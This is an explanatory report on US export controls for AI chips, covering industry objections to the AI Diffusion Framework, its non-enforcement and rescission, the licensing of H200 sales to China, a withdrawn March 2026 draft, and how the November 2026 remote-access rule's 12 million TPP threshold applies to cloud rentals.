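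The industry did not offer a competing estimate. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted heavy monitoring and record-keeping, and doubted that BIS had the staff to handle it while the government was cutting jobs. An estimate of time spent on forms also leaves out most of what companies complained about. They would have had to rebuild data centers, track chips across subsidiaries and wait for decisions. Patel and colleagues also objected that the framework would reduce customers' privacy. A cloud company would have had to watch what customers did on clusters of around 10,000 chips or more, which conflicts with services that hide the customer's work from the operator.

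### An advantage for the largest cloud companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that universal status seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. SemiAnalysis called the framework "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Patel and colleagues expected every major American cloud company to stay well above the required 50% of computing power in the United States, and safely above 75% in the trusted countries, for several years, so the limits would have restricted these companies little. CSIS noted that they also had compliance departments and security systems that covered much of what BIS wanted. A new company in a capped country would have had to build these from scratch.

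Oracle was an exception among the large companies because of its plans for Malaysia. Glueck complained that the limits of 25% for all capped countries and 7% for any one of them "effectively" reduced 143 countries to three and a half. He got this by dividing 25 by 7, which gives the smallest number of countries a company would need to use its full allowance. A company with a million H100-equivalents in total could have spread the 250,000 it was allowed across 50 countries, with 5,000 in each.

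The country caps also favored large companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that one big cloud company could have used up a country's whole cap and left nothing for its competitors. By SemiAnalysis's figures, one cluster of 20,000 GB200s, costing about $1 billion, would have been enough. The association also expected companies to apply early and ask for more than they needed in order to block rivals. Requiring a real purchase contract would have made this expensive, but it would not have helped a small company that took longer to raise money.

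The word "oligopoly" is still too strong. Patel and colleagues thought most of the larger specialist cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, would be unaffected, because they could expand in trusted countries and get licenses elsewhere. A company in a capped country could also apply for national status.

Even if the framework favored the biggest companies, they and their trade associations had reason to fight it, because an advantage over smaller rivals is worth less than the freedom to sell without limits. Microsoft, in effect, asked for both. It wanted the government to remove the caps, which restricted its own growth, and keep the security standards, which it could meet more easily than a small competitor. It may have had good security reasons for this, but the resulting rule would have put very little burden on Microsoft and kept much of the burden on smaller companies.

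### Government planning of a world market

Brookings described the caps as "government-mandated global compute scarcity", and Glueck called them "arbitrary market allocation". Nvidia accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". It also claimed that the framework would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. That claim was misleading, because an exception allowed sales of gaming cards to most of the world.

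Glueck's best argument on this point concerned the percentage limits for universal status. An American company that doubled its total by buying chips for use in Ohio could also double what it put in Malaysia, even if the new chips only ran customer service software. Having more chips in Ohio doesn't make the ones in Malaysia safer, so the limit makes little sense as a protection against theft or diversion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also thought the 7% limit added almost nothing to security, and they would have removed it.

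The percentages make more sense as industrial policy, and some supporters defended them that way. Anthropic wrote that the limits on foreign computing power and the requirement to build at home were meant to ensure that American firms built AI infrastructure in America. Other governments were offering cheap energy and large subsidies, and Anthropic feared that AI data centers would move abroad, as happened with solar panels and batteries, which Americans invented and China now makes. According to The National (2025), Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, argued that the United States and its allies had an "extraordinary advantage" in computing power and should be careful where they sent it.

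Anthropic had its own commercial interests. It competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for scarce chips, and it gets much of its computing power from Amazon, which could easily have qualified for universal status.

Critics were therefore right that BIS was planning a market, but it is less clear whether it needed to. Microsoft said it would spend more than half of its $80 billion AI infrastructure budget in the United States that year without being required to. The largest data centers of 2026 were in Tennessee and Indiana, although no percentage rule was in force. However, the planned expansion of OpenAI's site in the Emirates is the kind of offshore growth that Anthropic had in mind.

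### A rule without prior comment

In December 2024, SIIA, CCIA and three other technology associations sent a letter asking the Biden administration to work with industry before going any further (SIIA, 2024). When the White House announced the framework, CCIA (2025) repeated its concern about the rushed process. The same day, six associations, including the National Association of Manufacturers, objected in a letter that the administration had skipped the normal rulemaking process (National Foreign Trade Council, 2025). In its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association criticized a major change "rushed out the door days before a presidential transition".

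The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spent a year consulting the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. It published the framework as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public can comment on it. It delayed compliance for 120 days so that companies could study the framework and respond. But comments were due on May 15, 2025, the same day that companies had to start complying, so BIS could not have read the last comments and changed the rule in time. The Semiconductor Industry Association therefore sent its comments a month early.

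Companies had some warning of the framework because drafts leaked, and Oracle published two long attacks on it before it came out. Members of Congress also knew about it. On January 2, the leaders of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, supported the plan and asked for strict limits on dealings with companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines*, 2025). By April, Senators Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker wanted the Trump administration to withdraw the framework and propose an alternative (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

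BIS delayed compliance with the framework by four months, and it could have used that time, or the year before, to publish a proposal and collect comments. One defense of moving fast is that buyers stockpile when they know a restriction is coming. Anthropic made this argument against any pause in the framework, reporting that Chinese firms ordered $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the Trump administration began to require licenses for them. But the four-month delay had already given buyers time to stockpile.

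A normal comment period would probably have improved the framework, which had two conflicting sets of reporting dates, a certificate with no question about the current order and an exception with the wrong name. Export lawyers find such mistakes within days. Glueck asked BIS to withdraw the framework and publish it as a proposal, and thought 90 days would be enough.

The framework did at least give companies published thresholds to plan with, which are useful even to those that would prefer higher ones. In July 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the Trump administration's restrictions on new AI models amounted to "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He was talking about models, not chips, but his complaint was that businesses can't plan without written rules.

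### Which objections apply without country groups?

Several of the objections would disappear if a government sorted buyers only by the amount of computing power they wanted, with the same thresholds for a company in Paris, Warsaw or Mumbai.

| Objection | Target | Would it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Poland and Switzerland rank below France | Country ranking | No |
| India and Luxembourg have the same cap | Country caps | No |
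| One company can use up a country's cap | Country caps | Only if buyers share a limit |
| Every small order needs a certificate | Worldwide license requirement | Only if the lowest tier involves paperwork |
| Security conditions cost small operators more | Conditions for larger quantities | Yes |
| TPP does not show what the chips are for | Quantity | Yes |
| Limits tighten as chips improve | Quantity | Yes |
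| Customers turn to foreign suppliers | All of the above | Yes, if those suppliers ask for less |
| BIS did not ask for comments first | Procedure | No |

Almost all the objections from the governments of capped countries and the European associations were to the country ranking. DIGITALEUROPE mentioned that the caps could keep clusters too small for frontier training, but it proposed moving every EU member into the trusted group and did not ask BIS to change any thresholds.

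Most of the American companies objected to ceilings but said much less against requiring more checks for larger purchases. Glueck wrote that BIS could have written rules for dangerous uses and for certain buyers of "very high-volume GPUs". He wanted the government to find out who controlled the very largest data centers and who their customers were, and to regulate those. This is a volume threshold, though much higher than 1,700 H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the controls applied "regardless of use case or cluster size", which implies that size would be reasonable to consider. Microsoft opposed "quantitative caps" but accepted security checks on data center operators.

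These companies might have been less agreeable if BIS had proposed a pure volume tier, since they were recommending an alternative to a rule they wanted to defeat. Still, a threshold that triggers questions does much less harm to an honest buyer than a cap that ends its purchases, because the buyer loses some time and money but can then buy what it needs.

Oracle and Microsoft also supported keeping advanced chips away from China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the 2023 license requirement for companies with a parent in an embargoed country still applied worldwide, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A volume tier without country groups could therefore coexist with a ban on particular owners, as long as officials could identify the owners.

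The objections to quantity itself are harder to fix by changing the design. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the total processing performance (TPP) of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years, so any fixed threshold would soon catch ordinary orders. A supplier that asks large customers for documents will lose some of those customers to a supplier that doesn't, wherever they are based. Glueck's point about use applies to any count of chips. A bank with 20,000 chips for fraud detection would face the closest checks, while a small group with 500 chips and a stolen model would face almost none.

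## Why was the framework never enforced, and what did the government try instead?

The framework did not require compliance until May 15, 2025, after the Trump administration had taken office. The administration sided with the framework's opponents, and on May 13 BIS announced in a press release that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. But the text stayed in the federal regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, BIS allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, capped at a share of US sales. It also drafted a worldwide licensing rule in which checks again increased with the number of chips, but withdrew the draft after two weeks.

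### A rescission by press release

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the framework, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS's stated reasons closely matched the objections from industry and foreign governments. It said the framework would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged US diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It also promised a replacement.

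The law firm O'Melveny told clients that sellers could keep shipping to countries such as India and Switzerland without extra license reviews. The controls from 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, so a buyer in the United Arab Emirates avoided the new country cap but still needed a license.

BIS's press release "announced" a rescission on the web page but "initiated" one in the PDF. "Initiated" was more accurate, because repealing a regulation requires another regulation, and BIS had not written one. BIS also planned a narrower repeal than the press release suggested. The Federal Register listed the project as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda BIS said it intended to rescind only "portions" of the framework and to issue something more streamlined, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action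 Plan Final Rule* (2026).

BIS issued the framework without first asking for comments and eventually repealed most of it the same way, so it isn't obvious why the agency left the text in place for so long. Perhaps it wanted to publish a replacement alongside the repeal and could not get the rest of the government to agree on one.

### Was the announcement itself a rule?

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, whether BIS should have sent the announcement to Congress. BIS had issued it as a press release and had not submitted it to Congress or GAO. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule through a special procedure. If a disapproval becomes law, the rule is void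 and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form.

The Commerce Department argued that the press release was only the first step in a longer process. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, decided on May 12, 2026, GAO accepted this argument for the rescission, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. GAO did not accept the argument for the refusal to enforce, because enforcement staff already had their instructions and Commerce could not point to any draft or comment period that might change them.

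Commerce also argued that an agency may choose what to enforce, citing earlier GAO decisions on immigration. One concerned a Justice Department memo that told prosecutors to charge everyone who crossed the border illegally. GAO answered that the memo had changed only how prosecutors spent their time, not people's legal obligations. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside an entire regulation for everyone it covered, including its license requirements, reporting requirements and exceptions.

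The framework's text had not changed, but GAO's treatment of student loans helps to show why a policy of not enforcing it could still count as a rule. GAO decided that the Education Department did not have to submit its twelve-month suspension of penalties for missed payments as a rule, because payments stayed due, interest accrued and the penalties would return. BIS, by contrast, gave no date on which enforcement would begin and planned to repeal the obligations before they ever applied. Commerce had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the policy as an internal staffing matter.

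GAO concluded that the refusal to enforce was a rule and could not take effect until Congress had received it. Six days later, Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that both houses customarily treat the date of such a GAO opinion as the date the agency submitted the rule. The decision therefore gave Congress a way to vote on a policy that was already a year old, but a resolution would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

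Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision mattered to exporters. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, a post for the law firm Holland & Knight, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) thought the decision's practical effect was probably limited, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. The law firm Pillsbury was more cautious and advised companies to keep checking their sales against the framework, because the framework was still law and the government has five years to bring a case.

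Under the text of the framework, a seller needed a license to ship 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in June 2025. If it shipped them without one, a later administration could in theory have pursued it until June 2030. A separate rule, General Prohibition 10, bars companies from dealing in goods they know were exported illegally, so a firm that later serviced or resold the chips might also have faced legal risk. Pillsbury acknowledged that sellers could say they had relied on the press release. That looks like a strong defense, because the head of BIS had publicly told his staff not to enforce the framework, but a company's lawyers would still have preferred a repeal.

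### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The refusal to enforce the framework caused more serious confusion about a control that BIS had never meant to drop. This was the 2023 license requirement for companies with a parent in an embargoed country or Macau, wherever they took delivery. BIS originally put the requirement in section 744.23 of the export regulations. The framework moved the part covering the more powerful data center chips, such as the H100, into section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement.

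Then BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. A seller with an H100 order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have found that the old section didn't mention H100s and that BIS had said it was ignoring the requirement in the new section. On a literal reading, the absurd result was that the license requirement for weaker chips clearly still applied, because it had stayed in the old section, while the requirement for stronger chips seemed to have lapsed.

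On May 31, 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 requirement was older than the framework and had remained in force. Its policy of non-enforcement covered only sales to buyers without a parent company in an embargoed country or Macau, so BIS was enforcing the same paragraph of the regulations against some buyers but not others.

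BIS probably intended this from the start, and none of its public statements suggested that it wanted to free Chinese subsidiaries from licensing. Still, it took more than a year to say so. It also told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt pointed out that BIS did not define the term. BIS could have avoided most of this by leaving the 2023 paragraph where it was.

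### Sales to China, up to half of US volume

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, while the president imposed a 25% tariff on such chips passing through the United States. In a BIS press release, Kessler said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

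Until then, officials had presumed they would deny any license to export these chips to China. They would now judge each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the seller met a list of conditions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, the Chinese buyer had to screen its customers, and the seller had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order.

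One condition capped the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. Because every unit of a product has the same TPP, this was in effect a cap on the number of units. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for American use, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

In TPP, 500,000 H200s come to 7.9 billion, ten times what the framework would have let Poland or India import under its country cap through 2027. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because buyers in Poland and India would have had other routes under the framework, and the January rule did not assure Chinese buyers of a license. But it shows how differently the two rules used quantity. The framework's caps were meant to keep clusters in certain countries below a given size. Under the January rule, the amount China could buy rose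 with the chip's US sales, even if nothing about the Chinese buyers had changed.

Sellers had to report how many H200s they had shipped in the United States by the time they applied, which suggests that the limit was based on a running total. If so, China's allowance would stop growing once American customers moved to newer chips, but it would not shrink.

The January rule reversed BIS's earlier view that China should not receive even small quantities of chips in the H200's class, but only for direct exports from the United States. Officials would consider a Chinese company's application for H200s for its data center in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

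The Trump administration was also considering a cap of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, with AMD's comparable MI325 chips counting toward the same total, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). That is about 1.19 billion TPP per company, or one and a half times the framework's cap for a country. Few if any chips had shipped by then. In early March, Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported that the security conditions were holding up the shipments and might lead China to abandon them.

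### The draft of March 2026

On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. The press reported its contents a week later. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the draft would have required companies to seek US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. It exempted no group of trusted countries, so sales to buyers in France or Japan would have needed approval too.

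The requirements for a buyer depended on how many chips it wanted. Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing the draft, gave the thresholds only as numbers of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gave two of them, 1,000 and 200,000, in Nvidia GB300s. The conversions below use the GB300, with a TPP of 60,000.

| Size of the installation | What the buyer would have faced | Upper limit in TPP | In H100-equivalents |
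|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 chips | Simplified review, or an exemption with conditions | 60 million | 3,800 |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances between governments | 6 billion | 379,000 |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials | 12 billion | 758,000 |
| Above 200,000 | Talks between governments and investment in US AI data centers | None reported | None reported |

The draft's thresholds were very high by the framework's standards. The framework's limit for small purchases was 26.9 million TPP a year, less than half the draft's lowest threshold. Its highest ceiling for one company with national status, planned for 2027, was 5.064 billion TPP, below the draft's second threshold. The draft's top tier would have begun at 12 billion TPP, roughly the size of the world's largest data center in spring 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate.

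If the draft counted "chips" of any kind, its 1,000-chip threshold would have allowed 15.8 million TPP in H100s but 140 million TPP in Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Its limits would have loosened with each chip generation, while the framework's limits tightened.

A few orders of GB300s illustrate the effect on buyers. In each row, a Dutch company and a Malaysian company want the same number for use in their own countries.

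| Order | Dutch company under the framework | Malaysian company under the framework | Either company under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (6 million TPP) | A certificate to the seller | A certificate, with advance notice to BIS | License with simplified review, or exemption |
| 5,000 (300 million) | A certificate, which the seller forwards to BIS | License counted against the country cap | License and government assurances |
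| 50,000 (3 billion) | The same | National status, from the third quarter of 2026 | License and government assurances |
| 250,000 (15 billion) | The same | Above every ceiling for national status | Government talks and investment in the United States |

The Malaysian company would have gained the most from the draft at the top of the range. The draft would have allowed large projects if the governments reached agreement, while the framework had no route for a Malaysian company that wanted 250,000 GB300s in one country. The Dutch company would have been worse off at every size. The middle of the range looks badly designed, because a university that wanted 1,500 chips, or about twenty racks of servers, would apparently have needed the same diplomatic assurances as a cloud company that wanted 90,000.

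Under new conditions in the exemption for small installations, the seller would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have had to use software that stopped them from linking with other chips to form a cluster. The framework did not prevent a buyer from using several shell companies to make small purchases and then putting all the chips in one building. Software of this kind, if it worked, would stop those chips from forming a cluster, but a buyer with the chips in its possession would have time to try to remove it. If the software also blocked links within an installation, an honest laboratory with 500 chips could not have used them together to train one model.

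The investment condition came from deals that the Trump administration had already made in the Gulf. According to Tom's Hardware, licenses for the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The same terms elsewhere would have doubled the capital a buyer needed, and many companies that can afford a large cluster could not have raised that much. Tom's Hardware argued that the terms would double the price of the hardware, but that overstates the burden, because the buyer would own a share of the infrastructure it invested in.

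Like the framework's percentage limits on foreign computing power, the investment condition made more sense as industrial policy than as a security measure. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft could help address diversion to China. But he thought the license requirements were too broad, and that applying them worldwide raised the concern that the government wanted leverage over allies.

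The Commerce Department responded on X on March 5. It confirmed that officials were discussing new rules based on the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but denied that it was returning to the framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The denial was fair in that the reported draft had no country groups or national caps and did not cover model weights. But the draft shared the framework's worldwide license requirement and its basic method of setting stricter requirements for buyers who wanted more computing power. It would have burdened buyers in allied countries more than the framework would have.

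On March 13 Commerce withdrew the draft. The review was listed as ended on the government website, with no reason given, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security.

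Three days later, the department invited American companies to propose packages of AI technology for export, including chips, models and services. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, described a policy that combined tiered reviews for chips with government support for these packages. By the time the commentary appeared on March 24, only the support for packages was still official policy.

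### The formal rescission

BIS repealed most of the framework on November 19, 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centers. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. An agency rarely announces that others wrote its regulation, and the statement may be another sign of the disagreements the former official described in March.

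The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and several license exceptions. BIS kept the manufacturing exception (License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, or ACM) and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, and Morrison Foerster considered this a major development.

Both parts are useful to the controls that replaced the framework. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Without the framework's extension of the foreign direct product rule, sellers could have avoided the new requirement by shipping chips directly from a factory in Taiwan to an ordinary buyer in Brazil. The manufacturing exception probably matters most in Malaysia and Singapore, where many companies package and test chips.

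### Why quantity limits came back

Officials who called the framework disastrous objected to its fixed national caps and to rules that got in the way of sales and deals, much as Microsoft and Oracle had. They probably did not object to counting chips, because they repeatedly turned to quantity limits themselves in 2026. They did so for H200s sold to China, for individual Chinese buyers, for the whole world in the March draft, and in November for renting computing power to companies from embargoed countries.

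These volume limits don't independently confirm that volume is a good measure of risk. The January limit was tied to American sales, and the highest tier of the draft was largely a way to obtain investment. Convenience also explains much of the reliance on volume. The number of chips appears on every purchase order, BIS already had TPP in its regulations, and a threshold is far easier to write than a definition of a dangerous customer. These episodes also provide little evidence about how tiers work in practice, because the draft never took effect and the figure of 75,000 H200s per company was only under discussion when Bloomberg reported it.

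For direct sales of chips outside China, the administration ended up relying on the buyer's country and headquarters. The new license requirement for Malaysia exempts companies with an American parent, subject to reporting, but Bureau of Industry and Security officials mentioned no exemption for small orders in their summary of the rule. Under the framework, a Malaysian university could have bought 1,000 H100s with a signed certificate. It now appears to need a license to buy even one, while a Polish university can buy any number without a license.

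## How have US export rules set volume thresholds for renting chips through the cloud?

Until November 19, 2026, US export rules had no volume threshold for renting AI chips. The AI Diffusion Framework's few provisions on cloud customers depended on the model a customer wanted to train. The remote access rule then added a threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP), about 760 H100-equivalents. Companies now need a license for chips in a data center that supplies more than that amount of computing power to companies from embargoed countries.

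### Earlier rules on cloud customers

A company that bought chips under License Exception AIA, the exception for trusted countries, promised not to rent them to companies from outside those countries for training a controlled model. A controlled model was an unpublished one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The promise did not cover other uses, so a Japanese cloud company could have rented 50,000 H100s to a Chinese company that wanted to run finished models or train one with 5 × 10^25 operations.

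BIS also keeps a list of "red flags", warning signs that a company should resolve before proceeding with a deal. In red flag 28, added with the framework, BIS told cloud providers to ask customers from outside the trusted countries about exporting model weights. A rented chip stays in its data center, but the customer can send the finished model abroad as a file.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China has no volume threshold for renting chips either. The Federal Register text requires the Chinese recipient to screen remote users and block unauthorized ones, however few chips they want to rent.

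The Commerce Department had proposed a more general check in January 2024, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and no final rule appears to have followed.

### When does a rental need a license?

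BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia. The new section 744.24 narrows this gap by controlling the chips in the data center, not the rental contract.

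A seller needs a license to ship advanced chips to any country if it knows the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

The requirement can also apply long after the sale, because US export law treats a change in a chip's use within a foreign country as a transfer. Suppose a Finnish operator buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. The seller, who knew nothing of this plan, needed no license, but the operator needs one before the new service starts, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that took no part in the original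 sale. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain American chips, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of US content does not apply.

Read literally, the license requirement depends on what the data center does, not on who will use the particular chips. If a seller knew that the Finnish operator was renting 800 H100s to the Chinese-owned company, it would seem to need a license for any additional advanced chips for that site, even chips meant for a Finnish hospital. This gives operators a strong reason to put customers from embargoed countries in a separate building, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating these customers.

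Officials will judge license applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing license requirement for companies from embargoed countries, but it is much looser. The Chinese-owned company in Finland would need a license to buy even one H100, with a presumption of denial, whereas it would need a license to rent H100s only if it rented 758 or more.

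### What counts toward 12 million TPP?

The threshold applies to the computing power that customers from embargoed countries can use, not to the size of the data center. A site with 100,000 H100s can supply 757 of them to Chinese companies without a license. As with the framework's limits, the number allowed is lower for faster chips.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips without a license | Full racks of 72 |
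|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | Not sold in these racks |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 1 |

It's unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power it supplies to different customers. In one passage of the rule's introduction, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" from an embargoed country, which suggests a separate count for each customer, but elsewhere it refers to "companies". Law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley uses the singular and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. The word "aggregate" in the threshold doesn't help much, since it could mean a total across chips or across customers.

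Adding all the customers' chips together seems the better reading. If each customer were counted separately, one data center could supply 750 H100s to each of fifty unrelated Chinese companies, or 37,500 in total, without a license. That would be hard to reconcile with a rule about data centers that supply "significant volumes of compute". A cautious operator would use the combined total until BIS clarifies the point.

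Operators must also add up computing power across linked data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if their network lets them pool resources, share work and copy each other's data so that they operate as one system. A digital connection is enough, even between distant sites. A cloud company with 30 sites, all linked, can supply 757 H100s to these customers worldwide before it needs a license. If none of the sites are linked, it can supply 757 at each, or 22,710 in total.

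This test makes sense for training, since a customer could otherwise spread one job over several buildings. But cloud companies also connect their sites so that one can take over when another fails, and the definition could cover a network built only for reliability. Whether it covers sites that the customer connects is also unclear. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and use its own software to divide work between them. The sites would then share a workload, but the operators might not know about each other.

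TPP measures speed, so the threshold as the law firms describe it does not depend on how long a rental lasts. A customer renting 1,000 H100s for four hours would exceed it, but one renting 700 for a year would not, even though it would get about 1,500 times as much computing done.

### Two linked sites and three customers

A hypothetical Japanese operator has data centers in Osaka and Tokyo that share workloads and back up each other's data. In 2027 it signs contracts with three unrelated customers, each with a parent company in China. All three want to train or run language models, and each keeps its chips once its contract starts.

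| Month | Customer | Site | Chips rented | TPP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | Osaka | 300 H100s | 4.75 million | 4.75 million |
| March | B | Tokyo | 250 H100s | 3.96 million | 8.71 million |
| June | C | Osaka | 60 GB300s | 3.60 million | 12.31 million |

If the operator has to add its customers' totals together, it crosses the threshold in June. It could rent 54 of the GB300s to customer C without a license but would need one to rent out all 60. It would need the license even if it had owned the chips for years, because renting them to C would change their use.

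The result depends on both the link between the sites and the way the operator counts its customers:

| | Customers added together | Each customer counted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sites linked | 12.31 million, license needed | At most 4.75 million, no license |
| Sites not linked | 8.35 million in Osaka and 3.96 million in Tokyo, no license | At most 4.75 million, no license |

The operator could avoid the license by cutting the link between Osaka and Tokyo before June, though this would make its service less reliable. All three customers would keep the same chips. But if any one of them rented 800 H100s at a single site, the operator would need a license under every reading of the rule.

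### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters a great deal to ByteDance, which CSIS had expected to become a very large tenant in Malaysia. Its TikTok app relies on such a system.

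If customer B in the example used its 250 H100s only to recommend products, and the operator could leave them out of the count, the total would fall to 8.35 million TPP and the operator would not need a license. But the customer could later use the same H100s to train a language model. To rely on the exception, the operator needs some way to know what its customer is running, and on many cloud services it can't see this. The operator could easily get a written promise from the customer, but the promise would be hard to check.

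BIS has answered the objection that TPP does not show what chips are used for, but only for one kind of work. Renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese bank for fraud detection would still put the operator over the threshold, even though fraud detection seems no more dangerous than recommending videos.

### Checking who owns the customer

Data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to find out whether anyone from an embargoed country owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This check is broader than the license test, which depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If a Chinese investment fund owns 30% of a start-up headquartered in Singapore but is not its ultimate parent, the start-up's rentals do not count toward the 12 million, but the operator is still expected to find out about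 the fund. One reason for the broader check is that a company can move its registered headquarters without moving the people who run it.

The rule also covers indirect access. If the Japanese operator leased 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean cloud company, which then rented them to customers in Beijing, the operator would have to count those customers. It would need to know who they are, but a reseller may not want to reveal its customers to a potential competitor.

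### Services that were already running

Operators that already supplied more than the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. They must "obtain" the license by then, not just apply for one, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly officials decide. Those that continue without a license may "face future export restrictions".

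That threat is serious for a data center company, which needs new chips every few years. It also suggests that export law applies awkwardly to a service that has not changed. If an operator legally imported its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since, it is hard to identify an export or a change of use in 2027 for BIS to license, though BIS can still deny the operator more chips. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

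### Why 12 million?

In the rule's summary and opening background, BIS explains the threshold's purpose but gives no calculation for the 12 million figure. It wants to keep US chips out of data centers "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced AI models. It lists dangers including more effective weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation. The text uses "SI" throughout because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the agency's rules.

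A Chinese developer could use 758 H100s to do useful experiments and adapt existing models, but could not train a competitive frontier model from scratch at one site. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would take 10.6 years to perform 10^26 operations. They would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

BIS's reason applies better to running models. Four GB300s can hold a model with one terabyte of weights, so the 200 allowed without a license could hold 50 copies, each serving several users at once. That is enough to run a sizable business or a large number of automated agents. Like the small-purchase limit, the threshold is too high to stop a small group from misusing a model.

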